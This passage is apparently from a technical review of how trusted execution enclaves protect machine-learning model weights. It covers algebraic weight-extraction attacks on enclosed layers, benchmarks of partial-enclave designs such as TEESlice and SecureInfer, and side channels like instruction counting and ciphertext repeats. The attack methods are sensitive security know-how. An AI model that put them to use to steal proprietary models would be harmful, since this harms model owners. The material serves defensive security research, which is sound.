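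Recovering everything takes d² + d queries, or about 16.8 million for a model with d = 4,096 inputs per token. A head usually has a much smaller inner dimension r, often 128, which limits the rank of W to at most r. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a number of queries proportional to rd is then enough. Here, rd is about 524,000, although the constant multiplying it may be large.

The sigmoid makes the method sensitive to errors, because a share close to 0 or 1 barely changes when the score does. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid this by choosing inputs that keep the shares near the middle. Their guarantee still requires the output error to shrink as the model gets wider, so it doesn't show that the attack would work at 16 bits.

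Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the weights of attention with several heads are not always unique. If all the heads have the same W, for example, moving part of v from one head to another leaves the output unchanged. This rules out a method that always finds the original weights, but it doesn't protect the model, since a thief can use any weights that compute the same function. A trained model is also unlikely to have identical heads. The better reason to think multi-head attention resists recovery is that Bhattamishra and colleagues found no general algorithm for it.

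Even then, part of the block is exposed. When the input is a single token, every head gives it an attention weight of 1, so an attacker can recover the sum of the heads' combined value and output weights with d queries. The hard part is separating that sum into the individual heads.

Putting attention and a feed-forward block in the enclave together doesn't necessarily prevent recovery. Bhattamishra and colleagues consider one attention head followed by a ReLU block without bias terms. Flipping the sign of every token leaves the attention weights unchanged but flips the sign of the ReLU's input u. Since ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, subtracting the two outputs removes the ReLU and leaves the simple attention problem. Single-token sequences then isolate the feed-forward block.

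To finish, the attacker needs a method that recovers the feed-forward block exactly. One existing method requires the hidden neurons' incoming weights to be linearly independent, which is impossible in a typical transformer because its feed-forward block has more hidden neurons than inputs. Another has milder requirements but would need changes to work on blocks without constant terms. The proof also leaves out normalisation and residual connections.

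### What depth adds

When the grouping has more layers, the attacker usually has to recover them in order. Abad and colleagues describe how, in a ReLU network, an attacker who knows the first layer can calculate the inputs to the second and look for its bends, then repeat the process for later layers.

The weights attached to a switched-off neuron are hidden, so one bend may reveal only some of a neuron's weights. The attacker can combine partial results by comparing proportions. If one bend gives (2, 6, 0, 4) and another gives (1, 3, 5, 0), the first two entries have the same ratio in both, so the two results probably come from the same neuron. Its weights are then proportional to (1, 3, 5, 2).

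Recovery is harder when the earlier layers squeeze their inputs into too few dimensions to test every weight. In *Navigating the Deep* (EUROCRYPT 2026), Haolin Liu and colleagues address this by combining equations from several bends of the same neuron. Abad and colleagues credit them with reaching deeper networks than earlier attacks. But errors from each layer still carry over into the next.

Some neurons never switch on or off within the number of queries an attacker can make. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) measured how often neurons switch for random inputs in 20-layer ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, trained on pictures of digits and clothes. The lowest switching probability in each layer fell exponentially with depth. In the tenth layer, a neuron's share of the bends in the network's output was roughly proportional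 to how often it switched, so a neuron that switches once in a billion inputs would take a correspondingly long search to find.

An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing, but a neuron that is always on affects every later layer. Ito and colleagues left out one always-on neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. The estimates improved with more bends but then levelled off, because omitting the neuron had distorted the equations. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks.

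An always-on ReLU slows the attack but does not make the model safe. It acts as a linear step, and Ito and colleagues show how to infer its effect from bends in the next layer. Their copy matches the original as long as the neuron stays on, which it almost always does. Their attacker sees only the model's final label, whereas an enclave's owner would see the grouping's numerical output. That output makes bends easier to find but does not help with a neuron that never switches.

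Measurements can also miss neurons with smooth activations. A GELU, for example, has almost no curvature when its pre-activation is far above zero, so the neuron goes undetected. Hasan and Vassilev suggest measuring around additional points to catch such neurons. In a deep grouping, however, the owner may not be able to reach a point where a particular neuron can be detected.

When several transformer blocks are grouped, the curvature of the output mixes contributions from every feed-forward block, attention layer and normalisation step. Shi and Fu say the main open step towards attacking a whole language model is a method for separating these contributions using only the final output. An owner who groups two or three blocks faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

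Multi-block groupings are the best remaining candidates for resisting recovery, but only because nobody knows how to attack them. Nobody knew how to attack smooth and gated blocks either, until researchers developed methods for doing so.

### What the enclave can deny an attacker

The attacks on larger groupings work only if the attacker can choose inputs freely, and most also need many small changes around one point. An enclave could reject tensors that an honest run of the model wouldn't produce. None of the five papers above tests this defence, so its value has to be inferred from what each attack requires.

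If one grouping's output passes unchanged through ordinary memory to the next, the enclave can attach an authentication tag, a checksum that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It can also encrypt the tensor so that the owner can't read its values in that memory. If the GPU computes on the tensor in between, the old tag doesn't authenticate the result, so the enclave has to check the computation, as Slalom does with Freivalds' algorithm.

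With sound checks, the owner can influence a grouping only through the model's ordinary input. The effect differs by grouping:

- **A linear layer, with or without its activation function.** Authentication barely helps, because the owner can solve for the weights using activations from ordinary runs.
- **Feed-forward blocks in language models.** Authentication should block the attacks described above. The owner can't change a token by a tiny amount, and choosing different tokens doesn't give independent control over every entry of an inner activation.
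- **Image networks.** The owner can still change pixels slightly, and the changes carry through to later layers. The first grouping receives the pixels directly, so authentication doesn't restrict the inputs there at all.
- **The first attention layer in a language model.** The attack on a single head needs varied tokens but no tiny changes. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens may supply enough of them.

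Authentication also doesn't stop the owner from training an imitation of one grouping on recorded inputs and outputs. Hasan and Vassilev use natural inputs to do this for the parts that curvature doesn't reveal. An owner with a closely related public model could start training from its weights. A similar attack on TransLinkGuard gained little, but that attacker had only a small dataset.

A query limit would have to be strict to stop the attacks that need the fewest queries. The 8,193 queries against the small GELU block equal the token rows in about eight 1,000-token prompts. The 28.5 million against a gated block would fill 28,500 such prompts, so they are easier to restrict without disturbing ordinary users.

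The enclave can't hide the number of inputs and outputs, because the accelerator's owner can count the entries in the boundary tensors. The number of hidden neurons stays inside the enclave, but Hasan and Vassilev assume that the attacker knows it, as do Shi and Fu. That assumption is reasonable for a fine-tuned model, which normally has the same dimensions as its public base model. Hiding the dimensions would matter more for a model that a company designed and trained from scratch.

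Designers have some control over precision. Running the grouping at 16 bits made recovery much less accurate for both ReLU and gated blocks, and many models already run at 16 bits. Rounding only the output protects less. When Shi and Fu ran a Qwen block at 64 bits and rounded its output to FP16, the median recovery error was 1.9%.

Residual connections do not hide a block's output. If the enclave returns x + g(x) and the owner knows x, the owner can subtract x to get g(x). Hasan and Vassilev also point out that adding x doesn't change the curvature, so their attack can skip the subtraction. Normalisation before the block complicates the attack by adding its own curvature. They avoided this by querying after the normalisation step, but an owner can't do that if the enclave runs normalisation and the block together.

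In a deeper grouping, residual connections may help the attacker. Plain ReLU networks can squeeze an input into fewer dimensions before it reaches the later layers, which makes those layers hard to test. A residual connection carries the original input forward alongside each block's output, so the attacker keeps more control over what the later blocks receive. Results on how depth affects recovery in plain ReLU networks may therefore overstate how well a stack of transformer blocks would resist recovery.

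### The groupings side by side

In the table, d is the number of inputs, m the number of hidden neurons, k the number of outputs and r the inner dimension of an attention head. Each row applies when the grouping's input and output cross the boundary in plain form.

| Grouping | Unknown numbers | Queries | Main conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | k(d + 1) | d + 1 | Varied inputs | Recoverable by solving linear equations |
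| Linear layer and activation function | k(d + 1) | About d + 1 if invertible, about twice that for ReLU | Varied inputs | Recoverable in the same way |
| Linear, ReLU, linear | m(d + 1) + k(m + 1) | About 2(d + 1) per hidden neuron, plus the search for bends | Chosen inputs, at least 32-bit precision | Accurate neuron recovery in small networks |
| Feed-forward block with GELU or SiLU | m(d + 1) + k(m + 1) | 8,193 for directions and 12,000 for the rest, at d = 64 | Chosen inputs, known hidden width | Most directions recovered, copies agree on 93–95% of answers |
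| Gated feed-forward block | m(2d + k) | 9.9–28.5 million in tests | Chosen inputs, known hidden width | Nearly exact at 64 bits, 0.9–4.6% output error at 16 bits |
| One attention head with one output | d² + d | d² + d, or proportional to rd | Chosen short sequences, small output errors | Proved recoverable |
| Multi-head attention | About d² + d per head, with one output | Unknown | Further assumptions about the heads | No general method |
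| One attention head and a ReLU feed-forward block | d² + m(d + 1), with one output | About 2d², plus those for the feed-forward block | No normalisation or residual connections | Recoverable if the feed-forward block is |
| Many ReLU layers | All layers' weights and constants | Can grow exponentially with depth for rarely switching neurons | Chosen inputs, high precision | Partly solved, with workarounds for always-on neurons |
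| Several transformer blocks | All blocks' weights | Unknown | Unknown | No known algebraic attack, though imitation remains possible |

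## Systems that enclose groups of layers, and how well they held

The attacks on enclosed groups of layers recover weights from inside the enclave. An attacker rarely needs those weights to steal a model, because most of the systems researchers have built leave nearly all the private weights outside. In the main published tests, attackers copied the exposed weights, replaced the missing ones with weights from a public model, and got most of the original model's accuracy. TEESlice keeps every private weight inside and resisted these attacks much better, but it needs a public model to build on.

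### A benchmark of five designs

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 systems from papers published between 2018 and 2023. They excluded Slalom, DarKnight and GINN because these can't protect a model from theft, Goten because it needs two enclaves that check each other, and eNNclave because it loses too much accuracy. The benchmark tests one system from each of the five families described earlier.

The main tests cover 12 cases, pairing each of three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) with each of four sets of images. CIFAR10 and STL10 each contain photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. CIFAR100 has 100 classes, and UTKFace contains faces labelled with one of four racial groups. Zhang and colleagues made each private model by training a public model further on one of these sets.

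The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker works out the private model's structure and downloads a public model with the same structure or an equivalent one.
2. The attacker copies the exposed weights from the GPU into the public model. Where the enclave hides a private weight, the public one stays in place.
3. The attacker sends images to the device, records the labels it returns and trains the patched model on them.

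Labels are limited to less than 1% of the original training set, which is fewer than 500 images for CIFAR10. The black-box baseline uses the same public model and the same number of labels but skips the second step. Against ShadowNet, the attacker first uses the public model to undo the weight disguise.

Li and colleagues later added ResNet34 and VGG19, which brought the total to 20 cases. The table's accuracy column averages the original 12 cases. The last two columns show the average, across cases, of the copy's accuracy divided by the baseline's.

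| System | Private weights in the enclave | Copy's accuracy | Relative to baseline, 12 cases | Relative to baseline, 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 84.2% | 4.28 | 4.57 |
| ShadowNet | None, but it disguises those outside | 78.2% | 4.28 | 4.56 |
| Serdab | First four layers | 78.8% | 4.03 | 4.10 |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 78.3% | 3.92 | 4.27 |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% | 76.0% | 3.91 | 3.85 |
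| Soter | Random 20% of layers | 73.1% | 3.76 | 4.20 |
| TEESlice | All | 29.1% | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| Whole model in the enclave | All | 24.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The figure of 4.24 for an unprotected model, quoted earlier, comes from the paper's introduction and differs slightly from the 4.28 in its results table.)

The ratios depend heavily on the number of classes. On UTKFace, the baseline attacker gets 45% to 49% right, so a full copy of the model is only about twice as accurate as the baseline. On CIFAR100 with VGG16, a full copy is 6.7 times as accurate. The average accuracies are easier to interpret, and they show that all five older designs let the attacker recover most of the model.

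The order of the five is less reliable. Soter had the lowest ratio in the first 12 cases, but Magnitude and Serdab had lower ratios when Li and colleagues added two more networks. Soter's results also vary widely between cases. The copy reached 37.60% with AlexNet on STL10, compared with 76.55% for an unprotected model. It reached 89.46% with VGG16 on the same images, compared with 90.03% for an unprotected model.

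### Why the exposed weights are enough

When DarkneTZ protects ResNet18 on CIFAR10, the enclave holds only the last layer, which has about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights. The exposed layers have already learned to turn a photograph into features that separate the ten classes, so the attacker only has to relearn the final step. The attacker's copy reached 87.55% accuracy, compared with 19.88% for a baseline attacker who had to learn the whole task from the same number of labels.

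Serdab instead hides the first four layers, which the attacker replaces with the same layers from the public model. The copy reached 93.94% in the same case, less than two points below the unprotected model. This is probably because the early layers of an image network detect edges and simple textures, which are useful for almost any set of photographs, so further training changes them little.

Enclosing a group of layers protects only the weights in that group. Training on private data changes weights throughout the network, so every trained layer left outside exposes part of what the company paid to train. Mao and colleagues raise this objection against all designs that enclose only some layers, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* calls the strategy "crude".

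The benchmark probably understates the problem, because its attacker uses only exposed weights and final labels. A real owner can also use each enclosed group's inputs and outputs to recover or imitate it, as the previous section described. Serdab's first four layers would be easy to imitate, since the owner chooses the input image and sees the output features.

### Systems built for other purposes

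DarkneTZ mainly aims to prevent membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular example was in the training data. It places the last layers in the enclave because its experiments suggested that only those layers reveal membership. Zhang and colleagues also tested this attack, and against DarkneTZ's usual setting it was right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

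Enclosing more of the last layers did make membership inference no more accurate than guessing. This required the enclave to do an average of 17% of the network's computation, compared with 82% to stop model theft. DarkneTZ's placement is therefore much better suited to its original purpose than to protecting weights.

Zhang and colleagues put AegisDNN in the same family as Soter but didn't test it. It is meant for systems such as self-driving cars and robots, where an attacker might corrupt the network's computation to cause a wrong output. AegisDNN finds the layers that matter most for a required level of dependability and runs them in the enclave. Li and colleagues note that it doesn't protect privacy, so its choice of layers is no guide to which weights to hide.

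### How much has to go inside

Enclosing more layers reduces model theft, but the share a designer needs to enclose varies with the dataset. Zhang and colleagues enlarged the enclosed part of each network until the stolen copy did about as well as the baseline. When they worked backwards from AlexNet's last layer, the enclave had to do 39.44% of the computation for STL10 and UTKFace, and 100% for CIFAR10 and CIFAR100.

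STL10 and CIFAR10 contain similar kinds of pictures in the same number of classes, so a designer could hardly have predicted the difference. Zhang and colleagues found no rule that would replace running the attack on each model. For each of the 12 cases, they tried four ways of choosing what to enclose. In 35 of the 48 combinations, the enclave had to run the entire network to match the baseline.

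| What the enclave holds | Average share of computation needed to match the baseline |
|---|---|
| Last layers | 82% |
| First layers | 95% |
| Largest weights | 91% |
| Random layers | 95% |
| TEESlice's private slices | 5% |

A defence can also look strong on one model because the attack itself failed. In the larger benchmark, the attacker's copy of a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR10 reached only 14.31% accuracy under Magnitude, close to the baseline of 12.07%, while the copy of the same network trained on STL10 reached 70.94%. Random guessing gets 10% on CIFAR10, so the attacker's training run probably went wrong, and a second attempt with different settings might succeed.

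*TensorShield* (2025) returns to enclosing only the most important weights, in this case the tensors (arrays of weights) that it identifies as critical. It concludes that this fully defends against both model stealing and membership inference, which would be a large improvement on the older selection methods. But Magnitude also enclosed the weights that seemed most important, and it looked secure in its designers' tests. Zhang and colleagues broke it by starting from a public model, which the attacker in those tests didn't have.

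### How TEESlice separates the private weights

The older designs train the private model first and split it afterwards, when private information has already spread through all the layers. TEESlice splits the network before training. Its steps are:

1. The company takes a public model as the backbone. Zhang and colleagues use ResNet18 in all their main tests.
2. It adds small private layers, called slices, that connect nearby backbone layers. Each is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer beside it.
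3. It trains the slices on private data, together with a number for each slice that sets how strongly the slice affects the result. The training penalises complexity as well as mistakes. The backbone's exposed weights never learn from the private data.
4. It removes the slices with the smallest numbers, retrains the rest and repeats this as long as the accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.
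5. On the customer's device, the enclave runs the remaining slices and all the activation functions. The GPU runs the backbone's linear layers.

During inference, the enclave masks the backbone layers' inputs and checks the GPU's results as Slalom does. It adds the slices' contributions before it applies each activation function.

This uses Slalom's split in a setting where it can protect the private part of a model. Everyone can already download the weights on the GPU, so the owner gains nothing by copying them and the enclave doesn't need to disguise them. The pads keep the owner from recording what goes into a slice and how the slice changes the result. Those records would make the slice vulnerable to the attacks in the previous section.

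eNNclave, one of the systems that Zhang and colleagues set aside, also puts public layers on the GPU. But its private layers all come at the end, so they have to work with whatever features the public layers produce. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this reduced accuracy by 34% on average. TEESlice lets private layers adjust the features at several points along the way, and its average loss was only 0.34%, leaving out AlexNet (where the ResNet18 backbone is better than the original).

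Some losses were larger than the average. Accuracy on CIFAR100 fell from 79.94% to 76.79% for ResNet18 and from 81.00% to 76.53% for ResNet34. TEESlice replaces ResNet34 with the smaller ResNet18 and some slices, which may be why its accuracy fell more.

### How secure TEESlice is

The copy of a TEESlice model beat the black-box baseline in eight of the 12 cases. For VGG16 on CIFAR10, it reached 30.87%, about twice the baseline's 14.62%. However, the attacker copying TEESlice started from its structure, which is built on ResNet18, while the baseline attacker started from a public VGG16, so the gap isn't necessarily evidence of a leak.

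Zhang and colleagues also compared attackers who started from the same public backbone and collected between 50 and 30,000 labels. Those attacking TEESlice did only 0.76% better than those attacking a fully enclosed model, so most of the apparent leak seems to come from the choice of backbone.

TEESlice's design is a better argument for its security than its test scores. The older designs are secure only if the private weights they expose are useless to an attacker, and those weights turned out to be useful. With TEESlice, everything on the GPU is either public or masked, so an attacker has nothing private to start from.

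That argument depends on a reliable supply of pads. Several reviewers of Zhang and colleagues' paper worried that a heavily used device would run out. Zhang and colleagues replied that the company could send a batch at setup and another when fewer than 5% remain. This would work, but the device would need to contact the company regularly.

### Where TEESlice does not apply

TEESlice can't protect a model that a company trained entirely from scratch, because such a model has no public part to put on the GPU. The company could publish its base model and protect only later training, but that would give away what may be the most expensive part. A company that has already fine-tuned all the weights of a public model can use TEESlice only by training again with slices.

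Language models suit this approach in one respect, because many companies adapt them with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a pair of thin matrices beside a linear layer. These matrices can serve as the private slices. Li and colleagues extended TEESlice in this way, but they tested the extension on vision transformers, which classify images. Accuracy stayed within 0.8 percentage points of the original, and the slices took about 0.1% of the computation. The tests did not measure resistance to theft.

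Their evidence on theft from a language model comes from three text classification tasks with BART, a small model, and text generation remains untested. The stolen copies averaged 55.49%, compared with 56.05% for the baseline and 81.46% for an unprotected model.

Attention is harder to protect because pads don't work well for the product of queries and keys, which both depend on the prompt. If the enclave masks a query q with r and a key k with s, the GPU computes

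(q + r) · (k + s) = q · k + q · s + r · k + r · s

Only r · s is known in advance. The enclave would have to compute q · s and r · k during inference, and each takes as much work as q · k.

The enclave can't send the queries in plain form either. In the first transformer block, the owner can calculate the input to the query projection from the prompt and the public weights. The owner could then subtract the public projection's output from the true query to get the slice's contribution, and solve for the combined effect of the slice's two matrices.

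Li and colleagues suggest replacing some attention layers with a version that multiplies activations only by fixed weights, which pads can protect. They acknowledge that this version performs worse, so they let training decide how many layers to replace. The public model also has no such layers, so their weights must be newly trained. If the company trains them on private data and puts them on the GPU, it exposes private weights and breaks the rule that makes TEESlice secure.

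### TBNet's one-way traffic

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) designed *TBNet* so that the enclave would release only the final answer and no intermediate results. They split the model into two parallel branches, one in the enclave and one in ordinary memory. After each layer, the exposed branch sends its result into the enclave, which adds it to the secure branch's result.

Both branches start with the original model's structure, and the exposed branch also starts with that model's weights. Training then moves much of what the model has learned into the secure branch. Next, the designers remove the least useful channels from both branches, then restore the last batch of channels they removed from the exposed branch. The two branches now differ in structure, so the owner can't learn the secure branch's structure just by looking at the exposed one.

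This prevents the owner from recording both sides of an enclosed layer, but it still leaves weights trained on private data outside the enclave. For a VGG network on CIFAR10, the exposed branch alone reached 69.80% accuracy without further training, compared with 90.72% for the complete TBNet model. On CIFAR100, an attacker who fine-tuned the exposed branch on the entire training set reached 65.59%, compared with 68.37% for TBNet. The CIFAR100 result is weak evidence of theft, because someone with the entire training set could train a good model without stealing anything.

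The exposed branch of a ResNet20 reached only 10% accuracy on CIFAR10, the same as guessing. Accuracy without fine-tuning is a weak test of the protection, as the attacks on weight disguises showed, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues report fine-tuning results only for the VGG network.

The exposed branch also adds fairly little accuracy. The VGG network's secure branch reached 87.57% on CIFAR10 when retrained to work alone. A designer who can accept a loss of about three points could enclose this smaller network and expose no weights.

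An owner who tampers with the exposed branch might learn more. The enclave adds the numbers it receives from that branch to its own, so very large inputs at the last step would far outweigh the secure branch's values and let the owner study the final layer almost in isolation. The TBNet tests don't include this kind of attack.

### SecureInfer's placement

*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) encloses much more of a language model's private weights. It keeps the query, key and value projections in the enclave, along with the attention products, the feed-forward linear layers and any LoRA adapters.

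The paper is inconsistent about where the activation functions run. Its abstract places the non-linear layers in the enclave, but its design section and placement table put SiLU and ReLU on the GPU, along with residual additions and element-wise multiplication.

SecureInfer masks transferred values with one-time pads, but the enclave can't remove a pad after SiLU is applied, because SiLU is nonlinear. If the GPU computes SiLU, it therefore has to receive the true pre-activations. The enclave then hides the feed-forward weights but reveals the output of one of the layers that use them.

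How useful that output is to the owner depends on whether the enclave masks the residual values. It could do so even though the GPU adds them, because a pad can still be removed after addition. If it doesn't, the owner can normalise the values to get the feed-forward block's input, apart from some fixed scale factors that a copy of the model can absorb into its weights. The owner then has both the input and the output of a linear layer. In LLaMA-2 7B, that layer has 4,096 inputs, so about 14 varied prompts of 300 tokens could be enough to solve for its weights.

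If the abstract is right, the enclave holds the whole gated block, including its activation function. The known attack on such a block took millions of chosen inputs, even for parts of small models. Keeping the activation function in the enclave, which takes little compute, could therefore raise the number of queries an attack needs from a few to millions.

SecureInfer may also protect more than it needs to. If a company adapts LLaMA-2 with LoRA and leaves the original weights unchanged, those weights are already public. TEESlice would put them on the GPU and enclose only the adapters.

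### SecureInfer's attack test

Nayan and colleagues tested SecureInfer on a four-layer model based on LLaMA-2. Their attacker had ordinary user access and trained a copy on the model's answers to its queries. In the main test, the attacker used 1,000 queries to train TinyLlama, a smaller language model, on a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. The copy matched 82.6% of the original's tokens without a defence and 56.4% with SecureInfer.

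SecureInfer uses two defences in this test: the enclave and random changes to the model's answers. The attacker sees only the answers, so only the random changes can affect the attack. Nayan and colleagues found that the model's output scores are nearly the same whether it runs on the GPU, in the enclave or split between them. The fall from 82.6% to 56.4% must therefore come from the random changes, not the grouping of layers, and ordinary users would receive the altered answers too.

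## Weights that leak from inside the enclave

The groupings described so far make the weights hard to recover only if the device's owner can't observe how the enclave runs. SGX encrypts an enclave's memory, but Intel doesn't promise to hide how long the code runs or which parts of memory it uses. Activation functions are a weak point because they process the secret pre-activations, and many common implementations run different instructions for different values.

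### Counting instructions inside an enclave

The untrusted operating system manages an SGX enclave's memory in 4 KB pages. The owner controls the operating system and can see which page the enclave is using, but not the data on it. A tool called SGX-Step interrupts the enclave after each instruction, so the owner can also count the instructions run on each page.

Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, used these counts to extract weights from networks that ran entirely inside an SGX enclave. Their attacker has full control of the operating system, chooses the inputs, and knows the code and the network's structure, but doesn't need physical access or the network's outputs.

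The main target was the exponential function, eˣ, which sigmoid and tanh use. The version in Intel's SGX library handles 11 cases separately, and ordinary values take longer than extreme ones. If x is above about 88.72, the result is too large for a 32-bit number and the function returns after 17 instructions. If x is below about −103.97, the result rounds to zero and the function returns after 18.

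The owner can therefore tell which side of a threshold a neuron's pre-activation falls on. The owner then varies one input and uses binary search to find the value at which the pre-activation equals the threshold. This gives one linear equation in the neuron's weights and constant.

Suppose the first neuron in the earlier example, with weights 2 and −1 and constant 1, used an exponential activation function. The owner could find these three points:

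| Input | Pre-activation |
|---|---|
| (43.86, 0) | 88.72 |
| (−52.485, 0) | −103.97 |
| (0, −87.72) | 88.72 |

Between the first two points, the first input changes by 96.345 and the pre-activation by 192.69, so the first weight is 2. Substituting the first point then gives a constant of 88.72 − 87.72 = 1, and substituting the third gives a second weight of −1. The owner needs at least two different thresholds, because with only one, a neuron with zero weights and a constant of 88.72 would fit every equation.

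### What the attack recovered

The main test network predicted insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer had 100 neurons with exponential activation functions, giving 1,100 weights and 100 constants. The attack recovered all of them, using one search for each of a neuron's 12 unknowns. With 20 steps per search, the average error was below 1%, and the whole layer took about 24,000 runs, plus some to find good starting values.

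If the layer's outputs had crossed the boundary, 12 inputs would have been enough. The side channel takes many more runs because each run shows only which path a neuron's activation function took.

Some weights were much less accurate than the average. After 20 steps, the largest error was about 560 times the average, possibly because of rounding problems with very small weights. Five more steps reduced the largest error by 94%.

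Exponential activation functions are unusual in hidden layers, so Spielman and colleagues also attacked a small network with two sigmoid layers. TensorFlow Lite's sigmoid code takes shortcuts for inputs above about 16.6 and below −9, and these thresholds were enough to recover the first layer.

The second layer yielded only partial information. For one neuron with five unknowns, the attack found 35 sets of inputs that reached a threshold, but it couldn't solve for the weights because it couldn't determine the sign of the pre-activation. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, which usually keeps the next layer's pre-activations far from the outer thresholds. The exponential function has six more thresholds between about −1.04 and 1.04, but its behavior there is the same for positive and negative values.

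### How the size of the grouping matters

Enlarging a grouping doesn't protect its first layer from this attack, because the owner observes each neuron's activation function directly. An attacker who sees only boundary tensors has to look for bends or measure curvature when the grouping contains a second linear layer.

The trace can also reveal how many neurons a layer has, since the enclave calls the exponential function once per neuron. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (2026) single-steps SGX enclaves to recover a network's architecture. Keeping the dimensions of a grouping secret is therefore a poor defence, even for a model that a company designed from scratch.

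A larger grouping better protects the later layers. If the enclave accepts plain inputs for many small groupings, the owner can inject extreme values into each one, which exposes the first layer of every grouping. A larger grouping leaves fewer places to inject values, and its earlier layers limit what reaches the later ones. But this protection depends on the weights and activation functions, and the owner could fill in the missing weights by training on the model's answers.

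The side channel could also weaken designs that keep linear layers outside the enclave and mask their activations. In TEESlice, for example, the enclave removes the pad before applying an activation function. An attacker who counts instructions could then learn whether the true pre-activation is above or below a threshold, however good the pad is. Spielman and colleagues didn't test such a split, but it would have this weakness if it used the same activation code.

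### Which libraries leak

Spielman and colleagues examined popular machine-learning libraries for activation code whose branches or memory accesses depend on the input. "Leaks" in the table means they found such code.

| Library | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, without compiler optimisation | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro, optimised for size | Safe | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
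| TensorFlow Lite | Safe | Leaks | Safe | Safe |
| TensorFlow on a processor | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| PyTorch | Safe | Not applicable | Leaks | Safe with vector instructions |

The entry for TensorFlow's exponential function is doubtful because Spielman and colleagues also write that it calls the standard Linux library, whose exponential function branches on its input. They didn't survey GELU or SiLU, but SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid and a common version of GELU uses tanh, so both could have the same leaks.

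The safer entries mostly result from programmers trying to make the code fast. Vector instructions process several numbers at once, and branches would slow them down. This protection can fail inside SGX, where the enclave usually has to rely on the untrusted system to report which instructions the processor supports. For PyTorch's softmax, an owner could falsify this report to force the enclave to use the leaky version.

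ReLU's safety depends on the compiler. TensorFlow Lite Micro's ReLU compiled to branch-free code with optimisation on, but to a conditional jump with optimisation off. In the second case, a debugger showed that the instruction count differed between positive and negative inputs.

A leaky ReLU has only one threshold, at zero, so the owner can recover each neuron's weights only up to a positive multiple. That is enough to build a working copy if the owner can also recover the next layer. The count also shows which side of zero the neuron is on, which determines the signs that were slow to recover in early attacks on ReLU groupings.

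### Constant-time activation functions

The remedy is to write activation functions that run the same instructions and use the same memory for every input. Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations* recommend keeping running time, code access and data access independent of secrets. A ReLU can use an instruction that selects the larger of two numbers without branching. An exponential function can limit its input to the valid range, then apply the same formula to every value. Constant-time versions of ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU and SiLU exist for a small Arm microcontroller.

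Spielman and colleagues don't measure how much this would slow the computation, but the effect should be modest for a large grouping. Non-linear steps take about 1.5% of VGG16's running time by Tramèr and Boneh's count, so making them ten times slower would lengthen the whole run by only about 14%. The relative slowdown would be greater in an enclave that computes little except activation functions. Vector code might avoid most of the slowdown, though programmers would still have to check whether individual instructions take longer for some numbers.

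Keeping code constant-time may be harder than writing it that way. A compiler can add branches that the programmer avoided, so developers have to check the compiled program. Pornin (2025), in *Constant-Time Code*, expects such failures to become more common and argues that constant-time programming is becoming infeasible in general.

Recent Intel processors offer AEX-Notify, an optional feature designed to prevent single-stepping. It would stop the owner from counting instructions precisely, but the owner could still see which pages the enclave uses. Researchers have also demonstrated single-stepping on AMD SEV and Intel TDX, so switching to either doesn't remove the problem.

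### Repeated values in encrypted memory

An enclave running constant-time code can still leak information through the values it writes to memory. Many enclaves encrypt memory deterministically, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. If the machine's owner can read the ciphertext, they can see that the value hasn't changed, though not what it is.

Floating-point results rarely repeat by chance, but activation functions make repeats common. ReLU outputs many exact zeros, and sigmoid's outputs for large inputs often round to the same value. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) identifies these repeats as the main cause of the leak it exploits.

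The attacker trains a separate network to turn a record of repeated values into weights for a surrogate model. To train it, the attacker uses their own models, which process the same type of input as the protected model but perform different tasks. For a two-class task, the attacker then needs a record of only one run of the protected model and doesn't have to query it or know its structure.

The recovered weights differ from the originals but perform the same task. On two-class image tasks, the surrogates reached 77–97% accuracy, compared with 90–98% for the originals and 50% for guessing. On tasks with ten ImageNet classes, one small surrogate reached 68–73%, while a vote among 21 surrogates reached 91–94%. An attacker who also had suitable images could start training from the recovered weights, and then needed about 15% as many labeled images as the original's training set to match the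 original, compared with at least 80% when training from scratch.

Putting more layers in the enclave doesn't prevent this attack. Yuan and colleagues tested smaller networks that ran entirely in the enclave, and a vision transformer with only its attention layers inside. On CIFAR10, the copies reached 78–82% for a fully enclosed ResNet and 79–88% for the transformer. A larger group of enclosed layers may leak more, because the enclave writes more intermediate results to memory.

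These results don't isolate the effect of grouping, since the networks differ. The records for the fully enclosed networks also came from a simulator, because the tool for collecting them from AMD SEV didn't work with the current firmware.

Intel TDX blocks the software version of this attack by returning zeros when outside programs read encrypted memory. Yuan and colleagues also suggest adding a little random noise to intermediate results before writing them, so that values stop repeating, but they don't test this. The underlying problem extends beyond AMD. Peng, Li and Zhang, in *Shadows in Cipher Spaces*, list ciphertext side channels among the flaws in enclave memory encryption and analyse another platform, Hygon CSV.

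### Reading the memory bus

An owner with physical access can bypass TDX's block by reading the encrypted data as it travels between the processor and the memory. In 2025, researchers demonstrated such an attack, TEE.fail, on server enclaves with DDR5 memory. The security news site CyberInsider reports that they placed a probe between the memory module and the motherboard, using second-hand equipment that hobbyists can buy.

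The servers encrypted memory deterministically and didn't protect it against tampering or replay of old data. The researchers extracted enclave secrets and signing keys from machines whose attestation status was still fully trusted.

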